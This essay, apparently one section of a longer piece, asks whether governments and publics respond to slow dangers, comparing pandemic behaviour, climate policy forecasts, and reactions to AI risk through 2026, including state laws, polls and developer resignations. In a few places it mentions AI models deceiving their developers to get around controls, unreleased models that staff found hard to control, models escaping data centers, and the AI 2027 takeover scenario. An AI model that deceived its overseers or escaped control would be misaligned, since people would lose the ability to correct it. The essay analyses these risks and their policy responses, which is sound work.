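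They then checked the model against phone data from 17 American states and found that it overestimated how cautious people would be. The model predicted that people would start moving around more once deaths were falling, but in most of the states they did so before deaths had peaked. Weitz and colleagues suggest that people got tired of being careful. In the simpler formula, this would mean that k shrinks over time. If k fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the plateau would double to 22 deaths a day.

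Waves alone don't prove that people are reacting, though. In the model in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), births keep adding people who have no immunity, which produces waves even if nobody pays attention to the disease. Awareness and fatigue make the waves last longer and lower the long-run share of people infected from about 5.8 percent to 1.6 percent. Births can't explain waves that came a few months apart in 2020, but the model shows why the shape of an infection curve isn't enough to infer how people behaved.

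### Staying home protected the person who did it

A reaction strong enough to stop one danger may be too weak to stop another. European lockdowns brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8. If R₀ was 3, a fall to 0.7 means the lockdowns cut transmission by 77 percent. The same cut would have reduced an R₀ of 2 to about 0.5 and quickly ended the epidemic. It would have reduced an R₀ of 8 only to 1.9, and the virus would have kept spreading through the strictest lockdown most countries managed. Martin used such examples to argue that the success of a late, strong reaction depends partly on luck.

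He also imagined how one might look with AI. Over a couple of years, the warning signs slowly get worse, a few safety researchers raise the alarm, and officials reassure everyone. Then attitudes suddenly change and governments restrict AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late. A later commenter was less hopeful, arguing that by the time of such a ban, developers might need only ten or a hundred times more computing power to reach superintelligence, and better algorithms could make up the difference. In that case, the commenter thought, the ban would last several years at most.

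Another commenter who replied to Martin had a more basic doubt. People who stayed at home in March 2020 were protecting themselves as well as helping to stop the epidemic, and the commenter suspected that the strong reaction happened only because staying home did both. The commenter admitted, with some embarrassment, to having planned to sit out the pandemic at home without expecting other people to have the same idea. If the suspicion is right, there is no reason to count on a similar reaction to a danger that people don't help to stop by protecting themselves.

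Some AI dangers resemble the virus in this respect. A utility that refuses to buy an AI agent with a record of killing people protects its own customers, whatever other utilities do. But suppose ten developers each contribute one percentage point to a 10 percent risk of human extinction. A developer that stops work gives up its whole business but only reduces the risk to its own staff from 10 percent to 9 percent. Even a well-informed developer might not stop out of fear alone. Only a rule that bound all ten developers would remove the danger, and in 2020 governments reacted later than many shoppers did.

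## What does the response to climate change show?

Climate change is a harder test than COVID-19 of whether people react, because those who act get less of the benefit. Staying at home in March 2020 made a person safer that same week, whereas a country that closes its coal plants pays the whole cost and gets only a small share of the benefit. Climate change does give people far more time to react, however. Both people who expect institutions to sleepwalk into an AI disaster and people who expect a reaction can find support in the record so far, since greenhouse gas emissions still aren't clearly falling but the worst climate projections no longer look plausible.

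### Emissions since the first warnings

The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to *UNEP* (2026), Carbon Brief's account of the latest Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). That is about as much as in 2024, a record year. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that. They are now more than 50 percent above their 1990 level.

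UNEP's report compares governments' pledges with the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which they promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The 2026 edition concludes that warming will now exceed 1.5°C whatever governments do. On the best path still open, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions to fall 18 percent below their 2025 level by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. If governments kept all their current pledges, emissions would fall 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035, which is between a quarter and a third of the cut needed by 2035.

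The remaining emissions gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints UNEP's summary. Measured against the path in the previous edition, it would have been 25 billion. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to UNEP's report, warned readers not to mistake the smaller figure for progress. The gap shrank because the old path is now out of reach and UNEP had to replace it with one that allows more warming. The new path still requires faster cuts, at 5.7 percent a year starting in 2025, compared with 5.0 percent a year starting in 2019 under the old one.

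Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. A story in which "the world" ignores climate change would still be wrong about a third of these countries. Among the largest emitters, emissions in 2025 rose in China, the United States and Indonesia and fell in India, Russia and the European Union, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*.

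If emissions had continued to grow by 1.7 percent a year over the last ten years, they would have reached about 63.8 billion tonnes in 2025, 5.4 billion more than they did. Some of that difference comes from slower economic growth in China rather than from climate warnings.

### How a high case became "business as usual"

Around 2011, climate researchers agreed on four pathways that every climate model could use as input. They named each one after the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap in 2100, in watts per square meter. The highest, RCP8.5 (Representative Concentration Pathway 8.5), combined a population of about 12 billion with slow technical progress and a huge expansion of coal, leading to more than 4°C of warming by the end of the century.

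Accounts of RCP8.5's purpose differ. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* describes it as showing a "business as usual" world with little or no climate policy. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), its developers designed it as a high-emissions scenario, and other people widely described it as business as usual. Both accounts are partly right. RCP8.5 left out climate policy, but its emissions were at about the 90th percentile of no-policy scenarios in the literature. The other three pathways had much lower emissions, so researchers comparing worlds with and without climate policy would naturally use RCP8.5 for the world without it.

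The label then led people to make two mistakes. They took an extreme no-policy scenario for a typical one, and they took a no-policy scenario for a forecast, because "business as usual" sounds like what will happen if everybody carries on as they are. Only the second mistake is sleepwalk bias. The first is about coal and population, and someone who is realistic about governments could still make it.

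The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to the label in their 2020 commentary *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, published in *Nature*. They noted that RCP8.5 generally requires a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, although global coal use had been roughly flat for several years. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, and they wanted researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

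Some of the replies were sharp. Michael Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, reused Hausfather and Peters's title to criticize them and contrasted their 3°C with the 3 to 5°C usually cited from IPCC projections. The climate modeler Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought this would change little of substance. Later that year, Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway itself, calculating that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters answered that this match depended on estimates of emissions from land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling behind the pathway. The first fifteen years can't settle the dispute, because the coal boom in RCP8.5 comes mostly later.

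A better defense of RCP8.5 is that warming could make soils and thawing permafrost release carbon. People could then emit much less than in the pathway and still face a good part of its warming. Engineers therefore have a reason to test a sea wall against RCP8.5, but this doesn't make the pathway's account of human behavior more believable.

The newest set of scenarios for climate models, ScenarioMIP-CMIP7, drops the 8.5 level because its designers judge that emissions that high have become implausible, given the cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent trends. The new set still has a high case, in which countries could weaken or abandon their current policies. It also leaves out some of the lowest pathways from the previous set, which assumed emissions cuts in the 2020s that did not happen. The response to climate change was therefore part of the reason for dropping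 the highest level, but it was too weak to keep those lowest pathways feasible.

### From 4°C to 2.8°C

In 2014 the IPCC reported that scenarios without further climate policy led to between 3.7 and 4.8°C of warming by 2100. The world was on course for around 4°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. UNEP now projects 2.8°C if governments continue their present policies. The projection has therefore fallen by about 1.2°C in a decade, which is nearly as much as the world has warmed since the 19th century.

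Only part of this fall is a response to the danger. The projection fell from 3.1 to 2.8°C between the 2024 and 2025 editions of UNEP's report, but PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) notes that changes in method account for 0.1°C of the drop. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes the rest to new national plans and measures.

Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for the whole decade, and separating the effects of policy from those of cheaper technology would be difficult even with perfect data. In an invented example, warming would reach 4.0°C without either, 3.7°C with policy alone, 3.5°C with cheaper technology alone, and 2.8°C with both. Policy then accounts for 0.3°C of the reduction if counted first and 0.7°C if counted second, because a law achieves more when clean power is cheap. Policy has also helped make clean power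 cheap. German subsidies paid for many of the early solar panels, and manufacturers, mostly in China, learned to make them for less as orders grew.

UNEP's summary adds that since 2015, solar and wind power have consistently grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Fossil fuels have grown more slowly than people predicted ten years ago. This is some of the best evidence in the climate record that forecasters underestimated a response, because it compares written forecasts with results. But that response came largely from manufacturers and their customers, and many of the customers just wanted cheap electricity.

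The improvement has recently stopped. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, up slightly from 2.6°C, and finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. It attributes the latest rise mostly to better data. UNEP's projection of warming if governments carry out their pledges has risen to 2.6°C, from 2.3–2.5°C a year earlier. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) attributes this increase to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and revised estimates of past emissions.

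These newer figures are also baselines, estimates of the warming that would result if governments neither strengthened nor repealed today's laws for the next 74 years, although news reports often say that the world is "on course" for 2.8°C.

### A model in which people react

A forecast of warming has to account for those later decisions. In *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (*Nature*, 2022), Frances Moore and colleagues built a model that generates climate policy instead of taking it as an input.

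In the model, people support climate policy, oppose it or have no strong view, and they influence one another. Public support pushes governments to act, though some political systems respond more readily than others. Policy reduces emissions and increases the use of clean technology, which gets cheaper with experience and makes the next policy easier to adopt. A new law can also change opinion directly by showing people what their society now approves of. The remaining emissions warm the planet, and people who notice unusual weather may become more worried. This effect is limited because people get used to recent weather, and those who already oppose climate policy tend to discount the evidence.

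Loops like these can turn small differences into large ones. Suppose that 10 extra points of public support lead to policies that later add another 6 points, those 6 lead to another 3.6, and so on. The total gain is 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 points. If each 10 points added 9 more instead of 6, the total would be 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 points, or the entire public. A forecaster who is slightly wrong about how opinion affects policy could therefore be very wrong about the result.

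Moore and colleagues used past observations to rule out some of the model's possible settings, then ran it 100,000 times. The runs fell into five groups, with warming in 2100 ranging from 1.8 to 3.6°C above the 1880–1910 average. All five groups miss the 1.5°C target but stay well below the warming in RCP8.5, and UNEP's 2.8°C is near the middle of the range. The number of runs in a group isn't a reliable measure of its probability, because it depends on which settings the researchers allowed, and the data left many of those uncertain. The model is more useful for showing what a forecast of climate policy depends on. The most important factors included how people perceive climate change, how responsive political institutions are, and how cheap and effective clean technology becomes.

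### The response that was due by 2025

One group of forecasters predicted a strong reaction and gave dates. In 2018 the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported network of investors, commissioned a project called the Inevitable Policy Response. In the project's first full scenario, *The Inevitable Policy Response*, PRI told investors that markets had not priced in a forceful tightening of climate policy. PRI predicted that events would force governments to act, and that the longer they waited, the more abrupt the change would be. It expected announcements to accelerate between 2023 and 2025, when the Paris Agreement called for a review of progress and then new pledges. PRI called this a "high conviction policy-based forecast, not a hypothetical scenario", so it is fair to judge it against what governments did.

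In *The Inevitable Policy Response*, Fulton and Ling (2021) updated the forecast with the views of more than 200 policy experts. Joe Biden had just become US president and China had promised to reach net zero emissions by 2060 when they wrote that the inevitability of the response "looks validated". The table compares several of their forecasts, and one from the first scenario, with what happened.

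| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| The US announces a national carbon price by 2025 | It did not |
| India has already ended investment in new coal power | In 2023 the government planned at least 80 gigawatts more by 2032 |
| China stops building new coal plants after 2025 | In 2024 it started building more coal capacity than in any year since 2015 |
| The US has a comprehensive policy on farm emissions by 2025 | It did not |
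| France, Germany and Italy end sales of fossil-fuel cars in 2035 | The EU adopted this rule in 2023, and the European Commission proposed loosening it in December 2025 |
| EU policy supports a carbon price of $75 a tonne by 2030 | The market price passed $75 before the end of 2021 |
| World coal demand peaks by 2022 at the latest (first scenario) | Demand set new records in 2023 and 2024 |

The forecasts did well in Europe and badly almost everywhere else. The US Congress did react, but not as forecast. In 2022 it passed large subsidies for clean energy, and in 2025 a new Congress cut many of them back. Fulton and Ling had listed similar subsidies as a possible surprise. A forecaster who correctly predicted the strength of the 2022 reaction could still have been wrong about 2026.

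The overall result is also far from what the project expected. In PRI's first scenario, carbon dioxide emissions from energy fall by an average of 4.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2050. But in 2025, emissions from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4 and 1.1 percent. Much of the forecast relied on the new round of pledges, which "barely moved the needle" on expected warming, as UNEP's director put it (Tandon and Keating, 2025, *UNEP*). Climate Action Tracker finds that progress stalled for five years, including the whole period when the acceleration was due.

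The project has since become somewhat less optimistic. Its 2021 scenario had carbon dioxide emissions falling by 80 percent by 2050 and an even chance of holding warming to 1.8°C, according to PRI. After Donald Trump's reelection, the project surveyed about 250 experts for the Inevitable Policy Response's *2025 Transition Forecast* (2025), and Sustainable Investor reported the result under the headline *Trump Increases Chance of Overshooting 1.8°C*. The 2026 survey points to about 2°C, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. That is still 0.8°C below UNEP's figure for current policies, so the experts still expect governments to do much more than they have so far. They may be right, since the century has 74 years left. But if every delay only makes the coming response more abrupt, missed dates can disprove the dated forecasts but not the general thesis.

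Schubert suggested that people who want action have a motive to predict disaster, but PRI had a motive to predict tough laws. Its scenario was meant partly to persuade investors to act early, and investors who sold their coal shares would have less reason to oppose such laws, so the forecast could help to bring them about. The project is only one case, and its forecasts shared many assumptions, so its misses can't be used to estimate how common the error is. They do show that people who think carefully about reactions can expect too much from governments in the same decade that others underestimate solar manufacturers.

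### Large, late and insufficient

If governments did little more until warming reached 2°C, and then cut carbon dioxide emissions to zero in a straight line over thirty years, warming would peak at about 2.3°C. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at today's level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. These cuts would still allow as much carbon dioxide as fifteen years at today's level, which adds about 0.3°C. Starting the same cuts at 1.4°C, roughly where the world is now, would limit the peak to about 1.7°C.

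Replacing nearly every power plant, furnace and engine in the world within thirty years would be one of the largest collective efforts in history. It would keep warming about 2°C below the level in RCP8.5, but it would still breach the Paris Agreement. We would therefore learn very little from asking only whether humanity had reacted.

Starting late also does more lasting damage with climate change than it did in the pandemic. When people stayed at home, daily deaths fell within weeks. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so stopping emissions would keep the warming from getting much worse but wouldn't reverse it. UNEP's best remaining path brings warming back to 1.5°C only if people remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP isn't sure they can.

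A scenario writer therefore has to decide how much of the danger a response removes, and whether anyone can undo the damage done in the meantime. In a story about AI, sixty countries might restrict dangerous models while the countries that host the largest developers hesitate. Sales of security software might grow faster than predicted. Congress might pass a licensing law and repeal it three years later. And if somebody had published the weights of a dangerous model before the law passed, even a strict, permanent ban would leave thousands of copies in circulation.

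## How have people and governments reacted to AI so far?

In November 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that governments were already proving the sleepwalk stories wrong. Many writers on AI risk had assumed what he called an "inattentive humanity". As evidence against this, he cited the executive order on AI safety that President Joe Biden had signed that week, the international summit on the subject that Britain was hosting at Bletchley Park, and a hearing and discussions of legislation in Congress. He also cited a statement by prominent scientists that AI could cause human extinction and an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models.

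AI had done little harm by then and had barely affected the economy, so Barnett expected much stronger reactions as it grew more powerful. He wrote that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that AI's abilities would grow visibly over years, and that people naturally care about not being killed by AI. He worried more about bad rules than a lack of rules, and gave the example of a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the copying itself was legal. Some critics think the law discouraged research on cryptography.

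He also gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated world, for example, or have a second model judge whether the first was lying. Another suggestion was to make a model "drunk" by altering its weights and then question it. He didn't claim that such tests would catch every lie.

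### The replies, and what happened next

Harrison Durland wanted to know how often this much political talk had led to action in the past. He accepted that the news should change the minds of people who expected governments to do nothing useful. But he feared that officials would delay action, weaken it or aim it at lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis.

Greg Colbourn found the summit itself worrying because a moratorium on advanced AI was not being considered. He estimated that people were accepting a risk of catastrophe from AI of around 10 percent, at least a thousand times the risk they accept from nuclear power. When Barnett said he saw no strong evidence that only an indefinite worldwide pause would be enough, Colbourn replied that he saw no strong evidence against it. They agreed that governments were reacting but disagreed about how much they needed to do.

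Ulrik Horn suggested that politicians were paying attention partly because of effective altruism, a movement that had funded much of the early work on AI risk. His evidence was a ranking of think tanks on AI policy, and he admitted he hadn't looked closely at how it was compiled. If he was right, Barnett's forecast could defeat itself by making readers complacent. Barnett did tell them not to be complacent, and to work on making the rules good.

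Sammy Martin, who had written about late but strong reactions during the pandemic, agreed with Barnett. Britain's new AI Safety Institute already planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, although nobody had yet seen a model do this in earnest. Martin thought officials had done nothing because they didn't know what AI researchers knew, not because they were indifferent, as pessimists believed. Now that officials knew, he thought they would act, though not necessarily well.

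Some of Barnett's evidence did not last. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. The order had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, which made it the closest thing on Barnett's list to a binding rule. Congress still hasn't passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models. Durland's fear was a fair description of the federal government's later response. The big developers ignored the call for a pause. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests models.

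It is too early to call Barnett's forecast wrong. If he meant 75 percent, the middle of his range, and thought the rules had the same chance of arriving in each remaining year, that chance was about 12 percent a year. There would then be about a two-thirds chance of three years passing without the rules, and his forecast for the eight years left should fall only from 75 to 63 percent. California's SB 53 has come closest so far. It requires developers to report certain serious incidents, including when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. But Barnett predicted a requirement to look for deception, not just to report it. His wording also leaves it unclear whether a state law would count.

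By April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett described himself as more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less likely to support heavy regulation, so he wasn't simply predicting what he wanted.

### What have governments done?

Durland's worry is a good reason to sort reactions by how much they could protect people. *Attention* means people talk, worry or protest. A *proposal* is a measure that nobody has to follow yet. A *binding rule* is a rule that somebody can be punished for breaking. A *measured effect* is evidence that a reaction reduced harm or risk.

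Most of the binding AI rules in the United States come from the states. The news site The Paypers compares California's law with New York's in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The National Law Review gives the new dates for the European Union's AI Act in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Transformer, a news site about AI policy, compares the main bills in Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

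| Measure | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Binding rule | In force since January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding rule from January 1, 2027 | Covers developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
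| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding rule from the start of 2027 | Independent audits of large developers every year from 2028 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Binding rule, postponed | Now due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts (US Congress) | Proposal | All three would let the government block dangerous models. None is law |
| US–China talks on AI | Attention, with some proposals | The two governments have announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |

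The state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. This is useful because officials can't react to an incident they never hear about, but a developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The penalties are also small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer the law covers. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, which would make it harder for a company to overstate how well it behaves. But the first year of audits begins in January 2028, a month after people lose their last good chance to keep control in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

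The EU has both tightened and loosened its AI rules. An amendment postponed duties covering AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, most of which should have applied from August 2026. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Lawmakers acted quickly against a harm with obvious victims but gave companies more time on harms that are harder to picture. The delay is of little use for predicting an AI takeover, since a rule about hiring software wouldn't prevent one, but it does show that lawmakers can postpone a binding rule after passing it.

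The bills in Congress go much further than the state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so they would not begin until July 2028 even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027. Hearings, lawsuits or a veto could delay them further. The draft has one Republican backer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Satisfaction With Country's Direction Falls to 18% in Gallup Poll* (2026) reports that Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November, which may help these bills, though Trump would still have to sign them.

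Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a "super intelligence" dialogue with China and an incident channel in September 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they agreed they needed some "joint guardrails", but the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details. The incident channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could matter a great deal if an AI escaped from a data center and one government suspected the other of an attack.

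None of these measures has a demonstrated effect yet. California's law has been in force for eleven months, but nobody seems to have published evidence on whether it has made models safer. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect.

### What does the public want?

Public attention to AI surged in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* describes the episode. Several polls that month asked Americans about AI.

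Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47 percent said they should slow down. Independent safety standards were supported by 86 percent, even if they slowed AI development, and opposed by 9 percent.

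*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll from the last week of September in which 64 percent of adults, including 54 percent of Republicans, held that view. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. But when asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent trusted neither, a larger share than chose either party. *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, of all the countries surveyed, the United States had the lowest trust in its own government to regulate AI.

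Democrats and Republicans differ more on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. A gap like this could make AI a partisan issue, and a law that one party passes might then last only until the other wins, as Biden's order did.

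Other surveys suggest that the worry had been growing before September. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who fear technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20 to 27 percent in a year. People elsewhere are more hopeful. In the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), 59 percent of respondents worldwide said AI products do more good than harm, though 52 percent said the products made them nervous.

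The September surge was also a smaller change than it looked. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, the kind of danger described in *AI 2027*. A politician could satisfy these voters with a law against deepfakes and weapons recipes, without reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

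These reactions show that people are paying attention to AI, but telling a pollster that companies should slow down requires no sacrifice, and AI competes with everything else voters care about. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, although it had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that in October voters' main priorities for the midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

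### Developers keep building

The people who know most about the strongest models seem to be among the most worried. After Coxon left Anthropic, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported on November 24 that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. In internal tests, staff had found these models, which were far more powerful than the public ones, hard to control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

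OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Holding back a model goes further than making a statement, but it is weaker than a binding rule because the developer can reverse the decision at any time.

Holding back a model's release also doesn't stop development. It keeps the model away from terrorists and scammers, but the model could still escape, or a spy could steal it. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Meanwhile, development is speeding up. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

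Secrecy can also weaken everybody else's reaction. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that AI progress would tend to slow itself down, partly because the public would turn against it. In a post about reactions to *AI 2027*, the team behind the scenario agreed that a backlash was a real and important effect. But they expected most of the dangerous development to happen in secret, over about a year, before the public had much new to react to. They thought private demonstrations would be enough to keep investors paying. If companies now withhold their strongest models for safety reasons, the public will see less of what those models can do, and the backlash may come later.

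The resignations could have a similar downside. In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Each departure can alarm the public and make hiring harder, but it also removes someone who might have argued for a shutdown when it mattered.

### Courts, customers and neighbors

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They sued before any disaster comparable to the one in the power-grid story at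 the beginning, where nobody sues even after four hundred deaths. But the lawsuit doesn't require the companies to do anything until a judge orders it.

Customers show much less sign of holding back. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Eleven months earlier, ChatGPT had a little over 800 million. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many Americans presumably use products from companies whose leaders they distrust. One person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and barely changes the risk of extinction, so continuing to use it isn't necessarily hypocrisy or sleepwalking.

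People have a much better reason to object to a data center next door, which might raise their electricity bills or use their water. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 72 percent would oppose an AI data center in their community. People who block one protect themselves, as they did by staying home in March 2020, but the company can usually build somewhere else.

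Even if the opposition made every data center more expensive, it might not buy much time. The authors of *AI 2027* discuss an estimate by the technology analyst Azeem Azhar that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data center by 15 to 17 percent. They reply that the computing power behind the largest models grows about fourfold each year. If costs rise 17 percent and budgets stay the same, developers can buy 1/1.17 of the computing power they had planned, and at that rate of growth they catch up after

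ln(1.17) / ln(4) ≈ 0.11 years

or about six weeks. To delay developers by a full year in this way, the neighbors would have to make computing power four times as expensive.

Organized protest against superintelligence is still small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else does, can draw only a limited number of protesters. Anger at AI billionaires is far more widespread. Campaigners could probably build a larger movement on that anger, but it might end up demanding higher taxes on AI companies instead of safer models.

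### Will 4 percent of Americans name AI?

*AI 2027* predicted that in 2027 only 4 percent of Americans would name AI in Gallup's monthly poll on the country's most important problem, so the forecast can be checked against data. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought it underestimated how much the public would dislike AIs that can hack on their own. In April 2025 *AI 2027*'s authors defended the number, arguing that the scariest abilities would stay secret and that even problems that worry many people have difficulty scoring high in the poll, where climate change had just scored 1 percent.

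For its July 2026 poll, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by phone and asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers don't offer a list of answers, and people may name more than one problem, so the answers add up to about 133 percent. Gallup's staff then sort the answers into categories, and the closest to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". The table gives percentages of adults, taken from the poll's topline results and Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

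| Problem named, 2026 | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of computers/technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Environment, pollution, climate change | 1 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| War in the Middle East | <0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cost of living, inflation | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |

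The forecast is for 2027, so it is too early for a final judgment, but the actual figure is well below it so far. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap. Gallup's margin of ±4 points applies to answers that about half of people give. For an answer that 4 percent give, the margin is about ±1.6 points, so a poll would rarely show 1 percent if the true figure were 4 percent. If 2027 looks like September 2026, the forecast will have overestimated public concern, which is the opposite of sleepwalk bias.

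I wouldn't yet rely much on the September and November polls to judge how people have reacted to the surge in attention to AI. Gallup's September interviews began at the start of the month and may have missed most of the surge. The November poll came after the surge, but EconoTimes' account of it gives no figure for AI, only 20 percent for inflation and 16 percent for the economy.

One of the two reasons given also looks weaker than it did in 2025, since employees have been telling reporters about the secret models. The other reason, that the poll is hard to move, is true of slow problems like climate change but not of sudden ones. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5 percent in February 2026 to 8 percent in April, and the share naming any economic problem rose from 16 percent in July 2007 to 86 percent in February 2009. An AI disaster that frightened people as much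 as a distant war does could push the share naming AI past 4 percent within two months.

Other forecasters do expect a jump. A Metaculus question asks what percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology the most important problem in January 2028. The estimate stood at 11.7 percent when 96 people had answered and at 19.3 percent when 136 had. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, while conceding that this probably sounds absurd to most Americans. These forecasts and the 4 percent forecast can't all be close to right unless opinion changes very suddenly at the end of 2027.

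The Gallup figure measures how many people think of AI first when asked to name the top problem, not how many are worried about it. Someone who is terrified of AI but can't pay the rent will probably say "inflation". So 73 percent can be concerned about human survival in the same month that 1 percent name technology as the top problem. The figure also misses some worries about AI, since Gallup might count a worker who says "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment. And it doesn't predict what governments will do, since climate change also scores 1 percent and Congress still passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022.

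### Awake or asleep?

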